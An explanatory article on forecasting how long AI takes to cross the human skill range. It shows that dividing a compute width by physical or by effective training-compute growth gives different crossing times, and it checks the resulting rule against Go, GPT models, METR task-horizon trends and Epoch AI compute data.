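# Physical or effective compute growth: turning the compute width of the human skill range into years

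## Compute width, growth rate and crossing time

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of text, images or practice games, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor, GPT-4 (2023). A later Epoch AI summary gives about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

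Numbers this far apart are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.8 OOMs more. Grok 4 took nearly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or 3.2 OOMs more. OOMs are logarithms, so multiplying two factors means adding their OOMs.

Models generally improve with more training compute, so compute can be used to measure skill. Suppose a model needs a hundred times as much training compute to match the champion at Go as it needs to play about as well as a weak human player. The time AI spends between the two levels is then the time training compute takes to grow a hundredfold. That time depends on what counts as growth. Developers use more FLOP in their training runs each year, and they also find ways to get more out of each FLOP. In this example, the crossing takes about three years if only the first kind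 of growth is counted, and less than two if both are.

### The human skill range and its width in compute

The human skill range is the span from a stated low level to the best human performance at one skill. The top is fairly easy to agree on but the bottom isn't, so a figure for the range means little without a stated starting point. Go beginners mostly lack practice, so a range that starts with them covers years of study as well as differences in talent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses that wide range and finds that computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play.

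A more recent estimate, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, shows how much the width of the human range depends on the endpoints chosen. The Lab placed groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models by treating each group's published test scores as if they came from a model. On technical and scientific tests, the average human was at 0.55, the domain expert at 2.54 and the top performer at 4.53. The expert is midway between the other two, so ending the range at the expert halves its width. The Lab estimates that AI models passed the average human in late 2022 and the domain expert in 2025, and extrapolates that they will reach the top performers around October 2027. These placements are rough, since most of the human groups have only two to four data points each.

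The restriction to one skill also matters, because a single scale across very different skills can rank people in an absurd order. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added common-sense tests to the technical ones, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The average people in the data had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but have historically been hard for AI models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

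Compute width is the same range measured in training compute, as the number of OOMs between a model at the bottom and a model at the top. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation of mental work, estimates this width for Go. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Each further doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Covering the 2,800 points would therefore take four to nine doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs, since a doubling is 0.3 OOM.

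Davidson then raises the starting point to a little below professional level, where a player can earn money from the game, because his interest is economic. With the same program, game and champion, the range shrinks to about 1,400 Elo points and the width to only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

The compute width of a single skill, 1 to 3 OOMs, is also much narrower than that of human work as a whole. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary of the same study, Davidson (2023) gives a best guess of 4 OOMs for the extra compute needed to go from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can perform all of them. He finds anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The gap is this wide partly because some kinds of task are far easier for AI than others, so AI can perform the easy ones long before the hard ones.

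### Two kinds of growth

Physical training compute is the number of FLOP that a computer actually performs to train a model. Based on training runs up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommends summarizing its growth as 4 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) gives the growth rate for frontier language models in three equivalent forms: 5 times a year, 0.7 OOM a year, and a doubling every 5.2 months.

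Algorithmic progress, the other kind of growth, covers improvements in methods or training data that reduce the compute a developer needs for a given performance. Some authors prefer the term "software progress", because better data may account for much of it and data is not an algorithm. An essay in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from Epoch AI, explains the idea with a graph in which a model's capability rises with its training compute. A better method moves the line to the left, so that every level of capability needs less compute, and the factor by which the compute falls is the efficiency gain. If that factor is 3 a year, a capability that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A developer can use the gain to reach the same capability with less compute, or to train a better model with the same compute.

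Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of current algorithms over those of a reference year. In a forecasting model that also separates physical from effective compute, Epoch AI describes effective FLOP as the physical FLOP that a given performance would require if algorithms had not improved. A run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP with algorithms three times as efficient as last year's therefore counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP in last year's terms, although the hardware performs only 10²⁵ operations. As with sums in constant dollars, changing the reference year changes the total but not the growth rate.

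The single efficiency factor in this definition makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, so that the old and new lines on the graph are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from physical growth. Whether real improvements save a constant proportion is an important empirical question. The arithmetic below assumes that they do.

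### From width to years

The crossing time is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of the human skill range to the top. It is a distance over a speed:

T = W / g

Here W is the compute width in OOMs. The growth rate g, in OOMs a year, is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 4 times a year gives g = 0.60 and 5 times a year gives g = 0.70.

For effective compute, let c be the yearly factor for physical compute and a the yearly factor for algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is the product of the two quantities, so it grows by a × c each year, and

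g = log c + log a

Researchers often put algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, a figure that comes from statistical estimates across many language models. That is 0.48 OOM a year. Added to the physical rate it gives 1.08 to 1.18 OOMs a year, or growth of 12 to 15 times. (Adding the factors themselves, 4 and 3, to get 7 is a mistake.) For widths of 1 to 3 OOMs the crossing times are:

| Compute width | Physical compute only (4 to 5 times a year) | Effective compute (12 to 15 times a year) |
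|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 to 1.7 years | about 0.9 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 to 3.3 years | 1.7 to 1.9 years |
| 3 OOMs | 4.3 to 5.0 years | 2.6 to 2.8 years |

The step from the middle column to the right-hand one shortens every crossing by the same proportion. With physical growth alone the time is W / log c, and with both kinds it is W / (log a + log c). Take the second from the first, divide by the first, and W cancels:

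fraction of time saved = log a / (log a + log c)

If algorithms improve 3 times a year (a = 3), counting them shortens the crossing time by 44% when physical compute grows 4 times a year (c = 4) and by 41% when c is 5. These percentages don't depend on the width of the human range, but the number of years saved does. It is about three-quarters of a year or less for a width of 1 OOM, and up to 2.2 years for a width of 3. The saving reaches one half when algorithms improve as fast as physical compute grows. If physical growth slowed to 2 times a year while algorithms kept improving at 3, the saving would rise to 61%, so the choice between physical and effective growth rates matters more when developers can no longer scale up their hardware quickly.

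The *Takeoff speeds report* does the same calculation with different inputs. Davidson splits physical compute into the money a developer spends on a training run and the FLOP that each dollar buys. For illustration, he assumes that spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so they can be added, and the total of 110% means that effective compute grows by a factor of about 3 each year. Crossing a gap of 6 OOMs then takes about 13 years. Without the algorithmic term it takes nearly 20, so algorithmic progress shortens the time by 36% (40 divided by 110).

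The growth rate matters, but it may not be the most important input. Including algorithmic progress of 3x a year divides the crossing time by about 1.7. Moving the bottom of the Go range from intermediate amateur to just below professional divides it by 2, and Davidson's estimate of the Go width ranges from 1 to 3 OOMs, a factor of 3. The choice of endpoints therefore probably deserves at least as much care as the choice of growth rate.

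The rate g in the formula has to be the average over the whole crossing, because growth may not be steady. In the simplest version of Davidson's calculation, effective compute grows at 0.7 OOM a year at first and later at 0.4, once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used for their largest training run. He averages this to about 0.5, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years. The formula also assumes that the compute behind the skill grows as fast as the compute in the training runs that set the trend. This seems reasonable for a skill that language models pick up in general training. For a board game that needs its own program, compute may grow faster or slower than the trend, since a company can spend heavily on such a project for two years and then drop it.

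### A reference case

The calculations that follow assume a width of 2 OOMs, the middle of the range for Go. They treat it as a fixed-algorithm width, which comes from training one algorithm at different scales. A width based on the physical compute of models from different years, whose algorithms also differ, may need a different divisor. The calculations also assume that physical compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the value that Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites from Epoch AI's data, and that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year.

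Physical growth is then 0.65 OOM a year, and the crossing takes 3.1 years. Including algorithmic progress raises the rate to 1.13 OOMs a year and shortens the crossing by 42%, to 1.8 years.

Both growth rates are starting values that will change with new evidence, and the algorithmic rate is much less certain. The Epoch AI essay on software progress lists the estimate of 3 times a year among several others, most of them higher, and gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year across all stages of training, with an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50. The reference crossing would take 2.1 years at 2 times a year, 1.2 years at 10, and about ten months at 50.

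## Matching the growth rate to the way the width was measured

Dividing the reference width of 2 OOMs by physical compute growth gives 3.1 years, and dividing it by effective compute growth gives 1.8 years. The right forecast depends on how researchers measured the width, because one of their two methods already includes algorithmic progress.

A fixed-algorithm width comes from training one algorithm at several sizes. The Go width in the *Takeoff speeds report* is roughly this kind, because it is based on a single program.

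A researcher measures an observed-model width by finding the first model that performed at the bottom of the human range and the first that performed at the top, then taking the difference in their training compute. The later developer had better methods and data, and so needed less compute than the earlier developer would have needed for the same result. If algorithms improved between the two models, the observed-model width is smaller than the width with algorithms held fixed.

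Release matters here only through the gap between release dates. If a company trains a small and a large model with the same methods and releases both on the same day, the difference in their compute is a fixed-algorithm width.

### Matched and mismatched pairs

From here on, c and a are the physical and algorithmic growth rates in OOMs a year (0.65 and 0.48 in the reference case), so they can be added. T is still the crossing time.

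Suppose that the models at both ends of the range were at the frontier when they came out, and that their training compute was on the trend. Physical compute grows by cT OOMs during the crossing, and this is the difference a researcher will find between the two models:

observed-model width = cT

Algorithms improve by aT OOMs over the same years. A developer who wanted to build the later model with the earlier model's methods would have to make up for the missing improvements with extra compute, so

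fixed-algorithm width = observed-model width + aT = (c + a)T

Solving both equations for T gives

T = fixed-algorithm width / (c + a) = observed-model width / c

In the reference case, the fixed-algorithm width is 2 OOMs (a factor of 100) and T is 1.8 years. During that time, physical compute grows about 14-fold and algorithms become about 7 times as efficient, which together give the factor of 100. Someone who compared the physical compute of the two released models would find a difference of only about 14-fold, or 1.16 OOMs. Dividing that width by the growth rate of physical compute also gives 1.8 years.

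| Width | Divided by physical growth (0.65 OOM a year) | Divided by effective growth (1.13 OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-algorithm, 2.00 OOMs | 3.1 years (too long) | 1.8 years |
| Observed-model, 1.16 OOMs | 1.8 years | 1.0 year (too short) |

The 3.1-year estimate is too long by a factor of (c + a) / c, or about 1.7, because it leaves out algorithmic progress. The 1.0-year estimate is about 0.58 of the true time because it counts algorithmic progress twice. Better algorithms have already narrowed the observed-model width, and they also raise the growth rate. Both errors grow as algorithmic progress speeds up. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, using the wrong growth rate makes a fixed-algorithm estimate 2.5 times too long and an observed-model estimate too short by the same factor.

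A big practical advantage of an observed-model width is that the formula T = width / c doesn't require an estimate of the algorithmic rate a, the least certain number in the calculation.

The observed-model width only holds for the mix of hardware and algorithmic progress that produced it. Suppose physical compute growth slows to a factor of 2 a year while algorithms keep improving by a factor of 3 a year. Dividing the old observed-model width of 1.16 OOMs by the new physical rate gives 3.8 years. The correct figure is 2.6 years, because algorithms now account for a larger share of progress and the next pair of models will be closer together in physical compute. When the mix changes, it is safer to first convert the observed-model width to a fixed-algorithm width, by adding the algorithmic progress made between the two models, and then divide by the sum of the expected future growth rates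 of physical compute and algorithms.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a simple example of the conversion. Based on compute estimates for the two models, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* says GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2. It assumes that better algorithms contributed another factor of about 3, so the observed-model width is 2 OOMs and the fixed-algorithm width is about 2.5.

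Davidson divides widths by the growth rate of effective compute, which is the larger figure. This rate matches his unit of width, the "2020-FLOP", which is effective compute with 2020 as the reference year.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, about 15 months later. At today's growth rates, the observed-model width gives 3.1 years (2 / 0.65) for this interval and the fixed-algorithm width gives 2.2 years (2.5 / 1.13). Both figures are too long because OpenAI increased its training compute a hundredfold in those 15 months, far faster than today's 4.5 times a year. With the growth rates of that period, both calculations give 15 months.

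The better estimate of how long an equally large improvement would take at today's rates is 2.2 years. The 3.1-year estimate comes from assuming that physical compute still supplies the same share of the OOMs as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. On Davidson's figures that share was about four-fifths, but at the reference rates it would be less than three-fifths.

A fixed-algorithm width also depends on which algorithm the researcher holds fixed. Davidson's rough sense is that, once AI can perform 20% of language-based tasks, two more improvements of the GPT-2 to GPT-3 size would let it perform all of them. That suggests 5 OOMs. He lowers this to 4, partly because of the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. With that better division, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken less extra compute. (Gains of this kind,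 which change with the size of the training run, complicate the simple sum of a and c.)

An estimate can easily mix the two kinds of width. In another part of the same report, Davidson estimates how much compute AI would need to perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He notes that the economic value of AI had been doubling about every two years while training runs grew by about 1 OOM, and extrapolates to at least 3 × 10²⁸ 2020-FLOP. He takes the slope from physical compute but gives the answer in effective compute. He acknowledges in a footnote that including software progress would raise the figure.

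### A check against the length of tasks

We can try the rule on real data about the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then have an AI model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and for frontier models it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

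Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, instead plots METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The fitted slope is 0.694, so 10 times as much training compute goes with tasks about 5 times as long (10 to the power 0.694).

This is an observed-model slope rather than a fixed-algorithm one, because the models came out in different years from different companies and the regression has no term for release date or algorithms. The post's author says that the data can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used roughly as much training compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks, a gain that can't come from physical compute. Since the slope already includes algorithmic progress, the matching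 growth rate is that of physical compute.

On this slope, task length doubles with every 0.43 OOM of compute. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, each doubling takes 8.0 months. Adding algorithmic progress of a factor of 3 a year would shorten that to 4.6 months. For 2019 to 2025, METR measured a doubling every 196 days, or 6.4 months, which it rounds to seven.

The physical rate comes slightly closer, but both predictions fall outside METR's confidence interval of 162 to 223 days (5.3 to 7.3 months). Part of the problem may be that the regression treats the compute figures as exact. Many are rough estimates, and errors in them make the fitted line too flat. Compute explains 73% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale). If all of the remaining scatter came from errors in compute, the slope would be 0.95 and the physical rate would predict a doubling time of 5.8 months.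 The physical rate therefore gives between 5.8 and 8.0 months, a range that contains METR's figure. The effective rate gives 3.4 to 4.6 months, which is too short even at the upper end.

The growth rate has to come from the same models and years as the width. The post's second fit uses only four GPT models, which lowers the slope to 0.509. If these are GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a reader's comment suggests, then Davidson's factor of 100 and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply that physical compute grew nearly 9 times a year. At that rate, the slope gives a doubling every 7.6 months without any algorithmic term. Physical growth of 4.5 times a year would instead give 10.9 months, or 6.3 with algorithms included. The 6.3 is almost exactly METR's figure, so this fit seems to favor including algorithms, unlike the first, but OpenAI scaled up faster than 4.5 times a year in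 this period.

The slope is roughly the yearly growth of task length divided by the yearly growth of compute among the same models, so multiplying it by compute growth mostly reproduces the original trend in task length. The agreement shows that the calculation is consistent, but it isn't independent evidence of how fast algorithms improve. Getting that evidence would require measuring the slope with algorithms held fixed, across models of many sizes trained at the same time with the same methods.

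The post's long-range forecast estimates that a year of training on 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would provide about 10³¹ FLOP, enough for tasks that take a human 2.5 months. Tasks of 100 years would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, so the post concludes that AI of that ability is very far off unless software or hardware breakthroughs change the trend. But extending the trend this way assumes that algorithms improve only as physical compute grows. The 4-OOM gap is an observed-model width, which at the reference rates corresponds to a fixed-algorithm width of about 6.9 OOMs. If training runs stopped growing at 10³¹ FLOP and algorithms kept improving at 3 times a year, covering that width would take about 14.5 years. This is a long extrapolation and may well be wrong, but it requires no breakthrough, only the usual rate of progress.

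### The faster doubling since 2024

Task length has recently grown much faster than the seven-month trend. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. It found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the difference from earlier figures comes from the choice of tasks, because the old set of 170 tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

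The 131-day doubling is 4.3 months, close to the 4.6 months that came from adding algorithmic progress to the forum post's slope. This doesn't support the effective growth rate, because that calculation still counts algorithms twice. The acceleration means that physical compute grew faster, that algorithms improved faster, or that the measuring scale isn't even.

Faster growth in physical compute is an unlikely explanation. On the forum post's slope, a doubling every 89 days would require training compute to grow about 60-fold a year, compared with 5-fold in Epoch AI's data. Faster algorithmic progress could explain more, but the required rate is also extreme. At the reference rates, each doubling in the 2019 to 2025 trend took about 0.6 OOMs of effective compute, so a doubling every 89 days would need 2.5 OOMs a year. If physical compute still supplied 0.65 OOMs of that, algorithms would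 have to improve nearly 70-fold a year, above the 2- to 50-fold range in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. A 131-day doubling would require algorithms to improve about 11-fold a year, which is much easier to believe.

The scale probably accounts for some of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 5 or 6, so the recent trend begins in the range where horizons are easier to extend.

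The acceleration also appears beyond the easy stretch of the scale, however. METR estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Those two horizons, both past the easy stretch, imply a doubling time of under four months. Two models with wide error bars aren't enough to establish a trend (the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes), but they make it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to the scale.

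The human times behind the scale are also uncertain, since METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. This seems to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less stable. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time.

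The measure is close to its limit for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Even a perfect scale wouldn't reveal the cause, because compute data are missing for the models that matter most. When the forum post appeared, Epoch AI had no training compute estimates for o1, o3 or several other recent models. Readers of the post also pointed out that the type of training was changing. During 2025 developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, and two models trained this way, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sit above the line through the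 GPT models. Reinforcement learning of this kind counts as algorithmic progress because it gets more out of a given amount of compute. Its results also improve as developers use more compute for it, which is physical growth, and a single total for training FLOP can't separate the two.

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.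 Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders can't check it.

This suggests that a has risen while c has not, at least at Anthropic. But it can't explain the doubling times above, because the speed-up began in October 2025, when the 89-day trend was nearly complete, and the scores don't measure task length. Something similar may be true of the industry, since Epoch AI's essay remarks that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If a has risen, observed-model widths from earlier years are now too large, and dividing them by physical growth will overestimate crossing times.

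### When physical growth is the right divisor for a fixed-algorithm width

Dividing a fixed-algorithm width by physical growth alone makes sense in two situations. The first is when someone wants to know how long the reference crossing would take if developers kept buying more hardware but stopped improving their methods. The answer is 3.1 years. This is a hypothetical, and it becomes a mistake only if someone presents it as a forecast.

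If physical compute were frozen, algorithmic progress by a factor of 3 a year would take 4.2 years to cover 2 OOMs. Subtracting 1.8 years from 3.1 doesn't give this figure, because physical compute and algorithms combine by adding their growth rates in OOMs per year, not their times.

The other situation is a skill for which algorithms aren't improving. The rate a in the formula is specific to each skill, and the usual figure of 3 times a year comes from language models. If a developer only reruns an old game program on more hardware, a is zero for that game. The fixed-algorithm and observed-model widths are then equal, and both should be divided by the physical growth rate.

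Many skills probably lie in between, because some general improvements carry over to them and others do not. If algorithms for a skill improve by 1.5 times a year, a is 0.18 and the reference crossing takes 2.4 years. A forecaster with a fixed-algorithm width therefore needs evidence about algorithmic progress on that skill. Without it, 1.8 and 3.1 years are better treated as the ends of a range.

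## Records of training runs: the growth of physical compute

Both estimates for the reference crossing, 1.8 and 3.1 years, assume that physical training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. The evidence for about this rate comes from Epoch AI's database, which has training compute figures for 428 notable models released since 2010. Many of these figures are estimates because developers often don't report how many FLOP a training run took.

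### How Epoch AI estimates a training run

Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for training compute when one has been published. Otherwise, according to its *Data on AI Models*, it estimates the compute from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run.

The first method counts the arithmetic operations used in training. A standard language model needs about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, very close to the database's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

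The second method counts the machines, which helps when a developer keeps a model's size secret. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. It estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The database entry is 2.1 × 10²⁶.

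The compute estimate for a single model can be far off. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A tenfold error equals a year and a half of growth at the reference rate. Random errors mostly cancel out in a trend through hundreds of models, but a bias that grew over time, such as underestimating the newest closed models, would not.

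Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The line's slope is the growth rate in OOMs a year. For the 428 models, the fit gives growth by a factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though the headline figure published with it is 4.4.

### What the rate depends on

The recommendation to use 4 to 5 times a year dates from 2024. Epoch AI based it on several fits to models released up to May of that year:

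| Models | Start of period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent trend | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models, recent trend | mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
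| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 | 7 | 5 to 10 |

A model is notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, is historically important or has many users. A frontier model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

The 9.5 for language models is the outlier. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small in 2017 and catching up with the largest models of any kind around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. After that they could grow only as fast as the frontier, so a forecaster who used 9.5 would be extrapolating a one-time catch-up.

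The recent frontier rate of 4.2 excludes two versions of AlphaGo, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3. Epoch AI isn't confident about the slowdown around 2018, because its date and size change with such choices.

As a check, Epoch AI projected training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The test is weaker than it looks, because Epoch derived the rates partly from the models it was predicting. Fits that use only data from before GPT-3 range from 3.2 times a year for notable models to 6.9 for frontier models.

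Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, has the latest figure for frontier language models, whose training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. A research summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Over that interval, the reference crossing takes 2.6 to 3.3 years on physical growth alone and 1.6 to 1.9 years with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. The uncertainty about the historical rate therefore affects the crossing time much less than whether algorithmic progress is counted.

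### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018, and repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much the trends varied.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
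| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 from fitting training compute directly. They differ because the details missing from the database vary by model. For models with all three details, the product grows 4.3 times a year.

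Hardware utilization, the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, adds little to compute growth. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 models with an estimate. That would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI leaves it out of the main breakdown because the sample and the trend are small.

Training time is the factor least able to keep growing. Epoch AI cites economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. One reason is that a developer who starts a long run commits to the methods available at the start and misses improvements made during it. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes long runs less attractive, so a rise in a can lower c.

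In 2025, Redwood Research expected growth in physical compute to slow to about 3.5 times a year, partly for this reason. It multiplied growth in spending (about 2.6 times a year) by growth in FLOP per dollar (about 1.35 times a year). Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and dividing the current trend of 5 times a year by that factor gives nearly the same result, 3.6.

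### Why the trend is harder to read since 2025

Each main version of GPT used to take roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

Until around September 2024, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards. Developers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of 10 and keep the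 same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one made without them using $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, training data and spare compute for experiments, while Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding.

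Reinforcement learning also makes totals harder to estimate. One estimate is that developers could scale up this part of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, after which growth has to slow. Redwood Research guessed that reinforcement learning for o3 had already used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the same chip time yields fewer FLOP, and even someone who knew the hardware and the length of the run could be far off. It also isn't obvious whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that wrote its training data.

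Epoch AI's table of compute estimates ends in September 2025 and omits GPT-5, and the developers of closed frontier models released in 2026 don't appear to have published compute figures. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, from July 2025. The dashboard's total growth since 2020 is about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5 times a year. This also suggests that its trend ends in 2025.

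The trend may have continued without being publicly documented. Extending it from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could perform slightly more FLOP than that in 90 days at 40% utilization. The hardware for such a run therefore exists, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done one. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction has not been checked.

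### A test with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The period after GPT-4 is a test of whether physical training compute alone drives capability. If it does, progress should have slowed whenever the best models stopped using much more compute.

Training compute for the best models grew more slowly for a while after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI notes that over the next two and a half years, most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. The largest runs stayed near the old trend, reaching 24 times GPT-4's compute with Grok 4, but the largest models weren't always the best.

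Progress didn't slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, giving harder ones more weight. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the size of a point is arbitrary. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI later separated the models by type and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

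| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | less than about 6 × 10²⁵ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute and scored 4 points higher. GPT-5 later scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, but the highest score by any model rose only about 7 points over those months because o1 had already scored 142.7.

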